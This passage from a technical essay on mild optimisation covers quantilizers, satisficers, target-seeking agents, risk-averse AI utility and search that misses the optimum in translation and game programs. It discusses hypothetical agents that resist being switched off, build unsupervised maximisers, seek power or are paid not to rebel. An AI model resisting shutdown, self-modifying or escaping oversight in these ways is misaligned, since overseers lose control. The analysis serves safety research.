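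A 2023 proposal derives the amount of optimisation from a broader measure of the proxy's quality. The designer represents her uncertainty about each policy's true value as a probability distribution. She then uses held-out examples to find an upper limit on how badly, on average, that distribution predicts the true values of policies drawn from the reference distribution. Once the measure is shifted to be non-negative, optimisation can multiply this limit by at most 1/q, by the same reasoning as in the cost bound. The agent then follows the policy with the highest expected value in the worst case that the new limit allows.

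If the limit is on the average size of the error, the solution is always a quantilizer. With the broader measure, the best policy sometimes also leaves out the highest-ranked actions because their estimates are too uncertain. This gives a principled reason for excluding them, which Taylor's premises do not provide. The method also allows more optimisation as the proxy improves, without requiring anyone to choose q by hand.

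The evidence for this method consists of small artificial examples with an invented limit on the prediction error. The method also assumes that true value lies between 0 and 1, so it gives no way to handle harms of unknown size. As with the angle in Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule, a blind spot shared by the experts would make the measured error too small and the resulting q too low.

### The short-output objection

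One objection is that a quantilizer is nearly the same as a perfect optimiser that can output only a few bits. If so, it offers no more safety than restricting an AI system's output, an approach that researchers had already found unsatisfactory.

A quantilizer with q near 1/2ⁿ does roughly as well as an optimiser limited to strategies that take about n bits to describe. Suppose the reference distribution is random and gives any n-bit strategy a probability of roughly 1 in 2ⁿ. The best such strategy then takes up about that fraction of the distribution, so a quantilizer with q slightly below 1/2ⁿ must do at least as well. Conversely, suppose a random number generator draws a fixed list of strategies from the reference distribution. About one in 2ⁿ of them belongs to the top fraction 1/2ⁿ, so one should appear within the first few multiples of 2ⁿ entries. An optimiser can specify its position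 in the list with little more than n bits.

The usual reply is that this wrongly assumes the reference distribution gives every short strategy a substantial probability. If the distribution is based on human behaviour, a program that causes a catastrophe might take few bits to describe and still be something that people would almost never write. With q = 25 per cent, the equivalent optimiser can only choose among about four samples of human behaviour, which is very different from being able to send any two-bit command to a machine that will carry it out.

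On this reply, the equivalence holds, but a plan does not become dangerous merely because we can describe the agent as an optimiser. For the ten thousand plans, an optimiser with 3 bits can pick the best of eight sampled plans, which gives an expected true value of 8.0, and a quantilizer with q = 1/8 gets 8.5. The output is safe because few of the sampled plans are exploits.

The objection is stronger when the task is hard. Suppose people would find an adequate solution only once in a billion attempts. The quantilizer then needs a q of about one in a billion, equivalent to about 30 bits of output, and the cost bound allows any harmful action to become a billion times more likely. The bound then gives almost no protection unless serious harm is far rarer than success under the reference distribution.

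### Building quantilizers from language models

For moderate values of q, a designer can approximate a quantilizer without training anything. The agent draws N answers from a language model, ranks them by proxy value and picks one at random from the best qN. Each draw has probability π₀(a) of being answer a, and the agent picks any given draw with probability at most 1/(qN). Over N draws, the agent is therefore at most 1/q times as likely as the model to give answer a, and this limit holds exactly even for a small sample. If the agent keeps only the top answer, the method is best-of-n. For the ten thousand plans, choosing at random from the best 10 of 100 samples gives a true value of about 8.4, almost the same as an exact quantilizer with q = 0.1.

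Sampling becomes impractical when q is very small, since an answer from the top millionth appears about once in a million draws. The designer then has to train a model to produce such answers directly. One of the people behind a related proposal for risk-averse AI called training a quantilizer an open problem in a reply to a reader of Forethought's newsletter. LessWrong's wiki entry *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

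In principle, training with a small KL penalty and a pass-or-fail reward could produce a quantilizer, since the best policy is almost exactly a quantilizer if only answers in the top fraction q pass. But a real training run may not reach that policy, and we couldn't tell from its KL divergence whether a few rare answers had become thousands of times more likely.

Another idea is to train two networks against each other. One chooses actions, while the other searches for a cost that those actions incur far more often than the reference distribution does. A true quantilizer stays within the 1/q limit for every possible cost, but this method can enforce the limit only for costs the second network can learn. Laidlaw and colleagues' network for estimating probability ratios works on a similar principle.

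*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) considers a language model's own distribution restricted to outputs below a reward threshold, whereas a quantilizer restricts it to the highest-scoring outputs. The method uses this distribution to find bad outputs during training and make them less likely. Exact sampling is generally intractable, so the method trains a second model to propose outputs and reweights them to correct for the mismatch. A quantilizer for rare, high-scoring outputs would face the same difficulty, and errors in the second model could make it exceed its limit on probability ratios.

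*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) trains a model on how each answer ranks among the reference policy's answers instead of on its raw score. Ranks lie between 0 and 1 and are spread evenly under the reference policy, so a policy that maximises rank minus a KL penalty of strength β makes each answer at most 1/(β(1 − e^(−1/β))) times as likely as it was under the reference policy. With β = 0.1, this limit is almost exactly 10, the same as for a quantilizer with q = 0.1, so the expected cost has nearly the same bound. For the ten thousand plans, however, the true value is 7.9 instead of the quantilizer's 8.4, because the policy still gives some probability to lower-ranked plans.

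The way people sample from a trained model can undo such a limit. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* took its reference answers from the model's unaltered distribution, and early trials with narrower sampling gave less varied rewards and worse results. Its final evaluation of a Llama model, however, used a temperature of 0.6, which favours likely tokens more strongly. Suppose each token in a 100-token answer has a probability of 0.9, with one alternative at 0.1. A temperature of 0.6 makes that answer about 3,000 times more likely, even with no optimisation for the proxy. A designer who relies on a limit of 1/q therefore has to apply it to the answers that users receive.

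A quantilizer doesn't need to detect unfamiliar answers, unlike the caution penalty that Yu and colleagues added to best-of-n. But it usually passes over the best answer, even when the proxy is accurate.

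## Aiming for good enough: satisficers and target-seeking agents

A satisficer accepts any action that reaches a set score, whereas a quantilizer chooses from a set fraction of actions. The economist Herbert Simon developed the idea of satisficing in papers from 1955 and 1956 to describe how people and animals choose when they can't examine every option. For example, someone selling a house doesn't know what offers will come later, so she sets a price she would accept and takes the first offer that meets it. She raises the price if good offers come easily and lowers it if none come.

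Simon proposed the threshold as a rule for when the seller should stop searching, not as protection against a faulty measure. Whether it gives any protection depends on how the agent chooses among the actions that meet the threshold.

### Four agents with one name

Suppose an agent has to make 100 paperclips and can choose among three plans.

- The ordinary plan runs the machine as usual. It makes 100 paperclips with a probability of 99 per cent, and otherwise 90.
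- The guarded plan does the same, but first seizes the local power grid so that nothing can interrupt the machine. Its probability of making 100 is 99.99 per cent, and otherwise it makes 90.
- The grand plan converts every factory in the country. It makes a million paperclips with a probability of 90 per cent, and otherwise none.

People have used "satisficer" for all four of these agents.

| Agent | Rule | Plan it chooses |
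|---|---|---|
| First-match satisficer | Take the first plan found whose expected output is at least 99 | Whichever it considers first |
| Random satisficer | Pick at random among all such plans | Any of the three |
| Probability maximiser | Maximise the probability of at least 100 | Guarded |
| Capped maximiser | Maximise expected output, counting nothing above 100 | Guarded |

On the ten thousand plans, a first-match satisficer that draws plans from the reference distribution until one scores at least 8.5 needs about seven draws. Its expected true value is 8.5, the same as for a quantilizer with q = 15 per cent, because the two rules have the same probability distribution over plans. A random satisficer that weights acceptable plans by their reference probabilities also has this distribution. But if the search begins with the highest-scoring plans, the first acceptable plan is an exploit,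 so the protection comes from the reference distribution rather than the threshold.

The probability maximiser has no reason to limit its efforts, even though its goal is modest. Suppose it starts with a 1 per cent chance of falling short, and each precaution halves the remaining chance. The tenth precaution raises its probability of success by about one in 100,000 and the twentieth by about one in 100 million. Every further precaution still raises the probability, and the goal includes no penalty for taking it. The agent therefore buys a second machine, guards that machine, recounts the paperclips, checks the counter, and stops anyone from switching the agent off before it has finished checking. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, likewise expects an agent with bounded utility to count its paperclips obsessively.

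A designer could penalise the agent for each precaution. If the penalty were equal to a one-in-a-million change in probability, the agent would stop after 13 precautions. But the penalty has to reflect the harm that each precaution does, so it becomes another proxy.

Unlike a probability maximiser, a capped maximiser gives partial credit for falling short of the target. If the target is 100 paperclips and it must choose between 99 for certain and a 98 per cent chance of 100 with nothing otherwise, it takes the 99, while the probability maximiser takes the chance of 100. The capped maximiser still takes extra precautions, since each one slightly raises the expected output.

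It also matters whether the designer caps the expected number of paperclips or the number itself. A reader of Armstrong's post pointed out the difference between min(E[N], 9) and E[min(N, 9)], where N is the number of paperclips. A 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips gets the maximum score under the first objective, because the expected number is 10, but is worth almost nothing under the second.

When outcomes are certain, a cap works by creating ties. If the designer caps the scores of the ten thousand plans at 8, about 2,000 ordinary plans tie with the ten exploits, and choosing among them at random gives an expected true value of 8.5. With a cap of 10, only one ordinary plan ties with the exploits, and the agent takes an exploit 91 per cent of the time. A strictly increasing concave curve, such as a square root, creates no new ties and leaves the ranking of plans with certain outcomes unchanged,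 so the agent always takes an exploit. Slight uncertainty about the outcomes breaks the ties that a cap creates, in favour of whichever plan is most likely to reach the cap.

### Why a satisficer may build a maximiser

Armstrong's four-step argument is about agents that accept any strategy whose expected utility reaches a threshold, as the first-match and random satisficers do.

1. A satisficer for some utility function U accepts every strategy whose expected U is at or above its threshold.
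2. An agent that maximises U brings about at least as much expected U as one that satisfices it, since the maximiser always makes the best decision and the satisficer sometimes doesn't. Armstrong makes an exception for cases where other agents punish maximisers.
3. So if the satisficer has an acceptable strategy, it can also acceptably turn itself into a maximiser and leave the strategy to that maximiser.
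4. For an agent that can rewrite itself, this may be easier than carrying out a complicated strategy, so the agent will tend to do it.

He concludes that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers, unless the designer has programmed very good rules against such moves.

The first three steps show only that the satisficer's rule permits a maximiser. They also assume that the new agent has exactly the same U, is at least as competent, and takes few resources to create. The claim that satisficers "want" to become maximisers depends on the fourth step, which in turn depends on the order of search. A first-match satisficer that considers ordinary plans first will never reach self-modification. One reader asked why an agent already above its threshold would change. Armstrong replied that becoming a maximiser would meet the threshold, while remaining a satisficer might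 not.

Another reader gave an example in which it would not. A satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If it loses, it gets 8 paperclips. If it wins, the host offers it 9, and if it refuses those it gets 10. The satisficer knows that it would accept the 9, because 9 meets its target. Its expected winnings are therefore (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below the target. A maximiser would refuse the 9 and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9, so the satisficer can reach its target only by rewriting itself as a maximiser.

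The example depends on the agent applying the same threshold again at every step. An agent that could choose a whole strategy in advance and keep to it would plan to refuse the 9. It would not need to rewrite itself, but only because it would already be acting like a maximiser.

An obvious fix is to forbid the agent from letting its expected utility fall below the threshold after reaching it. Armstrong objects that the agent would blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reached the threshold, so that no new information could lower its estimate.

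Banning a satisficer from becoming a maximiser would not be enough either, because it could build one as a separate machine. That machine could keep running unsupervised after the satisficer had reached its target and stopped. One reader added that a machine that copies itself and makes paperclips would be very dangerous without being anything like a maximiser. Armstrong agreed that a rule against unleashing "a maximiser or something similar" would be very hard to write.

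Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, concludes from this problem that whatever makes an agent mild must also govern how it modifies itself and which other agents it builds. He calls a design reflectively consistent if the agent would approve of a successor like itself, and reflectively stable if it would approve only of such successors. A satisficer is consistent, since another satisficer may meet its threshold, but not stable, since a maximiser may meet it too.

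### Small errors that grow through self-modification

An agent could fail this requirement even if it came very close to maximising. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, study agents that can rewrite themselves at any time. One of these, the ε-optimiser, always takes an action whose expected value is within ε of the best available. It receives between 0 and 1 of utility at each step, and discounts the future by a factor γ per step, so the most it can expect from any point on is 1/(1 − γ). After t steps, the expected future value it has lost through self-modification can be as large as

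$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

The loss grows exponentially until it reaches its maximum. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the agent's tolerance ε is 0.01, so that the future is worth at most 10. Suppose also that a rewrite would make the agent useless from step 67 onwards. Judged at step 1, the loss is 10 × 0.9⁶⁶, which is slightly less than 0.01, so the agent can accept the rewrite. Judged at step 67, the loss is the full 10. With γ = 0.99, the same tolerance allows total failure after about 920 steps.

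Tětek and colleagues find no such growth in agents that optimise perfectly but have slightly wrong knowledge. If the agent's utility function is wrong by at most ε at each step, the loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ), or 0.2 in the example, however long it runs. This is the 2ε bound for full maximisation, summed over discounted time. Wrong beliefs about the environment or a wrong discount factor can cause larger losses, but those don't grow with time either. An agent that optimises perfectly rejects any rewrite that looks worse by its own standards.

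In this model, loose optimisation is more dangerous than a slightly wrong objective. But the comparison assumes that the objective is never wrong by more than ε, which rules out exploits. The result also describes the worst case, in which the agent has unlimited power to self-modify, faces no penalty for doing so and cannot be corrected by people. It shows that an ε-optimiser may accept a ruinous rewrite, not that it usually would. A satisficer has even more leeway to accept one, since it can choose a strategy far below the best as long as it passes the threshold.

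### Aiming low and keeping options open

A satisficer that never rewrites itself might still resist being switched off. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) prove in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that many decision rules tend to favour larger sets of outcomes. An agent that stays active can usually reach more outcomes than one that is switched off, so they connect this tendency with seeking power, by which they mean moving to states from which the agent could achieve many different goals.

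In the simplest example, Pac-Man can die at once, eat a cherry or eat an apple. The three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, which gives six arrangements. The satisficer picks at random among outcomes with a utility of at least 3.

| Utility of dying | Arrangements | Maximiser survives | Satisficer survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0% | 50% |
| 5 | 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 100% | 100% |

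The maximiser favours survival in four of the six arrangements and death in the other two. The satisficer favours survival in two and is evenly split in the other four. Turner and Tadepalli write that two-thirds of the arrangements strictly favour survival under every rule they compare, but by their own figures only one-third do under the satisficer.

The general theorem replaces survival and death with any two sets of outcomes, B and A. Suppose B contains n copies of A, meaning that n different swaps of outcomes each turn A into part of B without changing the overall set of options. Take any utility function and all the versions of it made by reassigning its values among the outcomes. At least n times as many of these versions make the agent favour B as make it favour A. The proof pairs each version that favours A with n distinct versions that favour B.

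Turner and Tadepalli prove this for every rule that chooses among options using only their expected utilities. These rules include maximising, minimising, choosing the best of k random options, satisficing with a uniformly random choice, and quantilizing from a uniform distribution.

That range makes the theorem less alarming than its title. An agent that picks one of the three outcomes at random survives two-thirds of the time, and so do the maximiser and the satisficer on average over the six arrangements. The tendency arises because the agent survives in more of the outcomes, and it requires no drive towards power. "Most" also refers to a count of rearranged utility functions. Designers don't choose among these at random, so the count is not the probability that a particular system will seek power.

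Whether the reference distribution is uniform matters a great deal for quantilizers. Suppose an agent can shut down or pursue either of two other outcomes, and the reference distribution gives shutting down a probability of 90 per cent and each alternative 5 per cent. A quantilizer with q = 50 per cent then shuts down at least 80 per cent of the time, whatever utilities the designer assigns. A first-match satisficer can also escape the tendency to avoid shutdown if it considers shutting down first, but a threshold alone does not remove that tendency.

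A learning system will seek power only if its training method can produce that behaviour. Turner and Tadepalli discuss *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which the player can reach far more final screens by leaving the first room than by staying there. DQN, an early learning algorithm, explores too poorly to leave that room under any reward of the kind they consider, so changing the reward cannot redirect it. They speculate that better algorithms will be easier to redirect and will therefore tend more strongly to seek power.

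### Passing a target from step to step

A threshold sets only a lower limit, so a million paperclips satisfy it as well as a hundred. Jobst Heitzig and colleagues have developed agents that aim for a particular expected total, called an aspiration, so overshooting is also a failure. The agent must stay on target through a series of uncertain events without requiring the same amount at every step.

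The agent first computes the lowest and highest expected totals it could achieve from each state s, V_min(s) and V_max(s). It does the same for each action a in that state, giving Q_min(s, a) and Q_max(s, a). It then either chooses an action whose range contains the target or chooses randomly among several actions, giving each its own target so that these targets average to the state's target.

Let E be the target attached to the chosen action. The agent records its relative position in the action's range, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top:

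$$\lambda = \frac{E - Q_{\min}(s,a)}{Q_{\max}(s,a) - Q_{\min}(s,a)}$$

When the environment moves to a new state s′, the agent sets its next target at the same relative position:

$$E(s') = V_{\min}(s') + \lambda\,\bigl(V_{\max}(s') - V_{\min}(s')\bigr)$$

Leaving aside anything gained during the step, V_min(s′) averages to Q_min(s, a) over the possible next states, and V_max(s′) averages to Q_max(s, a), so the new targets average to E. Repeating this argument at every step shows that the expected total equals the original target, provided that the target was achievable at the start.

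In the game show, the expected winnings range from 8.5 to 9 before the coin toss. A contestant with a target of 8.75 is halfway up that range. If it loses the toss, its target becomes 8, the only possible result. If it wins, its target becomes 9.5, so it picks the prizes of 9 and 10 with equal probability. Its winnings average 8.75 over both outcomes of the toss. A contestant with a target of 9 is at the top of the range, so it aims for 10 after winning. It refuses the first prize without having to become a maximiser, because its target changes with the circumstances.

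In a 2024 paper, Heitzig's group extended the method to several measures at once. The algorithm guarantees that the agent's expected totals fall inside a convex region that the designer specifies as acceptable. The computation grows in proportion to the number of combinations of state, action and next state. The guarantee covers finite tasks in which the agent never returns to an earlier state, and it requires a correct model of the environment. It does not automatically extend to learned versions, which estimate the ranges from experience. Trials have so far used small artificial environments.

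Many policies usually reach the same target, and the agent chooses among them using further safety criteria, such as preferring actions that change the environment less. Much of the protection comes from these criteria, because the guarantee covers the expected proxy value and not the true value. In the example of the ten thousand plans, an agent with a target of 8 could take a plan worth 8, or it could take an exploit 8 per cent of the time and a worthless plan otherwise. Both options have an expected proxy value of 8, but the second has an expected true value of −8.

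Unlike Armstrong's satisficer, a target-seeking agent has a reason not to build a maximiser and let it run freely, since that would overshoot the target. But the same loophole applies here, because the agent could still hit its target on average by building a maximiser with a tiny probability and otherwise doing almost nothing. Such mixtures are harder to find when the agent has targets for several measures. A reader of Armstrong's post argued similarly that an agent with many thresholds would find it harder to neglect something people value, since that thing would probably be tied to one of the measures.

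### Diminishing returns to resources

The concave-utility approach keeps full maximisation and changes what the agent maximises. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, applies the curve to the resources an AI controls and not to its score on a task. The recommended utility function is

$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-\alpha w}$$

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. This is constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), so called because an agent's attitude to a given gamble does not depend on how rich it already is. With α = 0.01, the AI would rather have $40 for certain than an even chance of $100 or nothing.

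The purpose is to make it affordable to pay a misaligned AI not to rebel. Suppose the AI thinks a rebellion has a 50 per cent chance of winning it the universe and would otherwise leave it with nothing. If it valued resources linearly, people would have to offer it more than half the universe. Under the CARA function no amount of wealth is worth more than 1, so rebelling is worth at most 0.5. If the AI is 51 per cent sure that people will keep their promise to pay it x dollars, cooperating is worth

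$$0.51\,\bigl(1 - e^{-0.01x}\bigr)$$

This exceeds 0.5 once x reaches about $394. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, that is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day.

No payment works if the AI considers a successful rebellion more likely than payment. The curve makes unlikely gambles unattractive, but it does not make the agent reject an exploit that is sure to succeed. Thornley and MacAskill accept that such deals may not work with extremely powerful AIs, and hope to use less powerful AIs to help align the more powerful ones. They also warn that too much risk aversion could lead an AI to steal $10 with near certainty instead of working for a likely $394.

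Concave utility comes closer than satisficing to meeting Yudkowsky's requirement of stability. A CARA agent has a reason not to build a successor that values resources linearly, because the successor would accept gambles that the agent rejects. Forethought adds that facing many gambles gives the agent no reason to change. Many risk-averse agents would reject one gamble but accept a long series of independent ones, whereas a CARA agent that rejects each gamble also rejects the series.

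Despite this stability, the agent may go to extremes for tiny gains in certainty. An AI with $10,000 and α = 0.01 would pay about $8,600 to remove a one-in-a-million chance of losing everything, although the expected loss is one cent, because its last few thousand dollars add almost nothing to its utility. Diminishing marginal utility can therefore encourage the behaviour that a reader of Forethought's newsletter claimed it was needed to prevent: an AI finishing its task and then using up the world's resources to be sure it had measured the result correctly.

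Thornley and MacAskill discuss a related danger, that the AI may disobey instructions that slightly raise the risk of a catastrophe. They argue that payment helps here too, because the AI could use it to make the catastrophe less severe. If the AI is more than 90 per cent sure that it will receive and spend its pay even if the catastrophe happens, it will tolerate instructions that make the catastrophe about ten times as likely. But if the initial risk is very small, an instruction might multiply it by 1,000, and the AI would then have to be more than 99.9 per cent sure. Thornley and MacAskill therefore advise companies not to combine this kind of risk aversion with the unconstrained goal of maximising welfare.

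Developers can safely train an AI only on small gambles, so the proposal depends on the learned attitude carrying over to enormous ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to choose cautiously at low stakes, then tested them at astronomically high stakes. The caution partly carried over, but not consistently enough to be a reliable failsafe.

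Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, described the disposition to the model instead of showing it sample choices. They wrote first-person statements such as "I am risk-averse" and gave them to a copy of the model, the teacher. They then trained the original model, without the statements, to match the teacher's probabilities on open-ended problems. Two Gemma models came close to matching their teachers on a benchmark of hypothetical gambles, but two Qwen models improved much less.

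The ranking changed when the researchers altered the format, for example by hiding the gamble inside a longer task. The best character-trained versions of the two Qwen models then made the risk-averse choice 90 and 95 per cent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 per cent for models trained directly on benchmark answers. On the Gemma models, direct training did as well or better.

A model can score highly on such tests by being cautious indiscriminately, because the cautious option is usually the right one. Dhoot and colleagues checked for this with gambles about which a CARA agent would be nearly indifferent, and the larger Gemma model was too cautious on every one. All four models also became more likely to prefer immediate rewards, although they had not been trained to do so.

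## Search that misses the optimum

Satisficers and target-seeking agents fall short of the proxy's maximum by design, but many other systems do so because their search fails to find it. The starting point, step size and order of the search determine which high-scoring actions it reaches, so missing the optimum can protect true value or harm it.

Suppose 101 plans are in a row, numbered 0 to 100. Proxy value rises steadily from 0 at plan 0 to 10 at plan 50, then falls to 2 at plan 90. True value equals proxy value for plans 0 to 90. Plans 91 to 100 are exploits with proxy values of 10, 20 and so on up to 100, and each has a true value of −100. An agent looks at every plan within r places of its current one, moves to the one with the highest proxy value, and stops when none has a higher proxy value than its current plan.

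With r = 1, the agent ends at plan 50, the best possible result, from 90 of the 101 starting points, and at plan 100 from the other 11. With r = 42, it ends at plan 100 wherever it starts. The order of search also matters, as it did for the first-match satisficer, which takes an exploit if it considers the highest-scoring plans first.

### The most probable translation

Machine translation provides the best-documented case of a search that gave good results because it missed the optimum. A neural translation model assigns a probability to every possible translation of a sentence by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Translation programs traditionally searched for the translation with the highest probability, so probability is the proxy value and translation quality is the true value.

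No program can check every possible translation, so most used beam search, which builds translations from left to right. It keeps the n most probable beginnings, extends each by every possible token, and keeps the n most probable results. It repeats this until the most probable result finishes with an end marker. With n = 1, this is greedy search. A beginning that drops out of the top n never returns, so beam search can miss the most probable translation.

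In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (2019), Stahlberg and Byrne measured how often this happens. Adding a token can only lower a translation's probability, so a program can abandon any partial translation that is already less probable than the best complete one found so far. Starting from the result of beam search, they used this rule to find the most probable German translation of each of 2,169 English sentences. BLEU, the quality measure in the table, compares a translation with a human translator's, and higher scores are better.

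| Search | BLEU | Sentences where the search missed the optimum | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, n = 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half the sentences, the model gave the highest probability to an empty translation. The three other models tested had the same fault. Even the best of them, a larger model, did this for 25.8 per cent of sentences.

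Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.8, and gives a probability of 0.001 to ending the translation immediately. A correct translation of 20 tokens then has a probability of about 0.012, which is higher than that of the empty translation. A correct translation of 40 tokens has a probability of only 0.00013, which is lower. Beam search with n = 10 discards the empty translation at the first step if at least ten first tokens are more probable than the end marker. In the experiment, too, the optimum was empty most often for long sentences, including almost all of those with more than 40 tokens.

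Most of the damage came from this bias towards short translations. Stahlberg and Byrne ran slower searches with length limits on 48 per cent of the sentences. On those sentences, beam search scored 37.0 and exact search without a length limit scored 27.2. Exact search also scored 37.0 when its translations had to be the same length as beam search's. It scored 37.9 when they had to match the length of the human translation, which a real translation program would not have. Once the length limits removed the effect of the proxy's main flaw, full optimisation did no harm.

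*MAP's not dead yet* (2023) argues that even perfectly trained language models will often have a degenerate output as their most probable one. For example, suppose translators leave one sentence in 10,000 blank and otherwise choose evenly among a million good translations. A model that matched them exactly would make a blank about 100 times as probable as any single good translation. Sampling at random from this model would produce a good translation 99.99 per cent of the time, but searching for its most probable output would always produce a blank if the search succeeded.

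### What beam search added to the objective

If finding the true optimum makes translations worse, beam search must favour something that the objective leaves out. Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020), in *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, looked for an objective whose exact optimum is the text that beam search finds. Let the surprisal of a token, uₜ, be minus the logarithm of its probability at step t, and let mₜ be the surprisal of the most probable token at that step. For greedy search, the objective is

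$$\ln p(y) - \lambda \sum_t (u_t - m_t)^2$$

where p(y) is the probability of the translation y. As λ grows without limit, the best translation under this objective becomes the one that greedy search finds. A similar penalty on sets of n translations gives beam search.

The equivalence explains little, because a very large λ forces the greedy choice at every step. But it led Meister and colleagues to the more informative idea that beam search favours text whose surprisal is spread evenly, which research on language suggests people also prefer. A globally optimal translation can include one very improbable choice if that choice lowers the total surprisal of what follows by enough, and the extreme case is ending the translation immediately.

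In the 40-token example, the correct translation has a total surprisal of 8.9 nats, or 0.22 per step, while the empty one has 6.9 nats in a single step. The empty translation therefore scores better on total surprisal. Adding a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared surprisals reverses this ranking for any λ above about 0.044, because that sum is 2.0 for the correct translation and 47.7 for the empty one.

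Meister and colleagues tested this squared penalty and several others on English-to-French translation. On 1,000 sentences, ordinary beam search scored 36.4 with n = 5 and only 14.7 with n = 500. The best of the modified objectives still scored 36.4 with n = 500. So a designer can add the missing preference to the objective and then search harder without losing quality, though the researchers needed human translations to choose the strength of each penalty.

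These results are strong evidence that beam search was compensating for a fault in the objective, but weaker evidence that the benefit came from evenness. The two penalties that measured evenness most directly performed worst. Meister and colleagues suggest this is because those penalties do not also penalise high surprisal. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from ruling out very improbable choices.

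More computing power can remove this protection, since the fall to 14.7 came from widening the beam with the same model and objective.

### Game programs that look further ahead

Searching harder can also worsen decisions when the proxy has no single large flaw. A game-playing program usually cannot search to the end of the game. It looks d moves ahead, scores the positions it reaches, and works backwards, assuming each player will choose the best available move. The score is the proxy, and whether the player can force a win is the true value.

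*An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* (Nau, 1982) studies a simple game invented by Judea Pearl. The board is a grid of squares, each containing a 1 with probability about 0.38 and otherwise a 0. The players take turns cutting the board in half and throwing one half away until one square remains. The player who moved last wins if that square contains a 1. A natural score for a position is the number of 1s left.

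Nau compared this with an "incremental" version that has the same rules and score, but a board on which closely related positions tend to be similarly strong. The table shows the chance of choosing correctly with ten moves left, when one move leads to a forced win and the other to a forced loss. The figures for Pearl's game come from exact calculation and those for the incremental game from 3,200 simulated games.

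| Moves the program looks ahead | Pearl's game | Incremental game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.5% | 88.2% |
| 2 | 66.6% | 90.1% |
| 4 | 65.8% | 93.3% |
| 6 | 65.0% | 96.2% |
| 8 | 58.1% | 98.4% |
| 9 or 10 | 100% | 100% |

In Pearl's game, a program that looks eight moves ahead does not choose much better than a coin toss, but the score is more accurate for later positions. With three moves left, a program that looks only one move ahead chooses correctly 95 per cent of the time.

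The problem arises because working backwards increases the error rate. Suppose the score misjudges 10 per cent of both won and lost positions at every depth. When the opponent is about to move, a position is won only if both possible replies leave the player winning. The program recognises such a position only if it judges both replies correctly, so it misjudges 1 − 0.9² = 19 per cent of them. It misjudges about 7 per cent of lost positions. After one more step back, to the player's own move, it misjudges about 14 per cent of positions, up from 10, and after four steps about 19 per cent.

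That calculation treats neighbouring positions as independent, as they are in Pearl's game. If two neighbouring positions were always both won or both lost, each would serve as a check on the other, and after two steps the program would misjudge only 4 per cent of won positions and 2 per cent of lost ones. The incremental game lies between these extremes, and its neighbouring positions are evidently similar enough for deeper search to help.

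Nau suggested that chess avoids the effect for the same reason, because a single move rarely turns a strong position into a weak one. According to *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022), later work by Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, *When is it better not to look ahead?* (2010), found the effect strongest when players have many moves to choose from, neighbouring positions differ greatly, and the score takes few distinct values. The effect was not widespread in real games, but it did occur in parts of chess and in some versions of the board game Kalah.

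Looking further ahead also changes the proxy, because the program maximises a score worked back from later positions. This is why accuracy can fall as lookahead increases to eight moves, then jump to 100 per cent at nine, when the number of 1s left is enough to determine the winner.

### Planning with an inaccurate model

An agent that learns how its environment works from a small amount of data faces a similar choice about how far ahead to plan. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) studies an agent that estimates the effects of its actions and then finds the best policy for its estimated model. The designer discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step, which corresponds to a horizon of about 100 steps. The agent can plan with a lower discount factor γ, which gives later rewards less weight.

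Suppose an action succeeded both times the agent tried it. A simple estimate treats success as certain, and a long plan may rely on that estimate dozens of times. A short plan relies on it less, but also ignores real consequences that arrive late. Jiang and colleagues prove that, for fixed rewards, lowering the discount factor γ reduces the number of policies that are optimal in at least one possible environment. At γ = 0 only one policy remains, provided no state has two actions tied for the highest immediate reward. With fewer policies to choose from, the agent has less opportunity to select one that looks good only because of errors in its estimates.

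Their bound on the loss from planning has two parts. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the first is

$$\frac{1}{1-0.99} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

which shrinks as the agent plans further ahead. The second grows with γ and shrinks with more data. The bound explains why an intermediate horizon might be best, but it can be too loose to guarantee anything. With 10 states, two actions and 10 observations of each action in each state, the 95 per cent bound exceeds 100 for every γ, and no policy could lose more than 100 anyway.

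The experiments are better evidence. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments of this size, and for each one drew 1,000 datasets at each of several sizes. They then compared how policies computed with different values of γ performed in the true environment. The average best γ rose with the amount of data but stayed below about 0.65, equivalent to a horizon of roughly three steps instead of 100. Choosing γ by testing on held-out data came close to the best fixed value at every data size.

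This protection covers errors in the agent's beliefs about what its actions do. If the reward omits a harm, a short horizon may help, because it rules out exploits that take many steps, or hurt, because it makes the agent ignore penalties that arrive late.

### Checks that accept wrong answers

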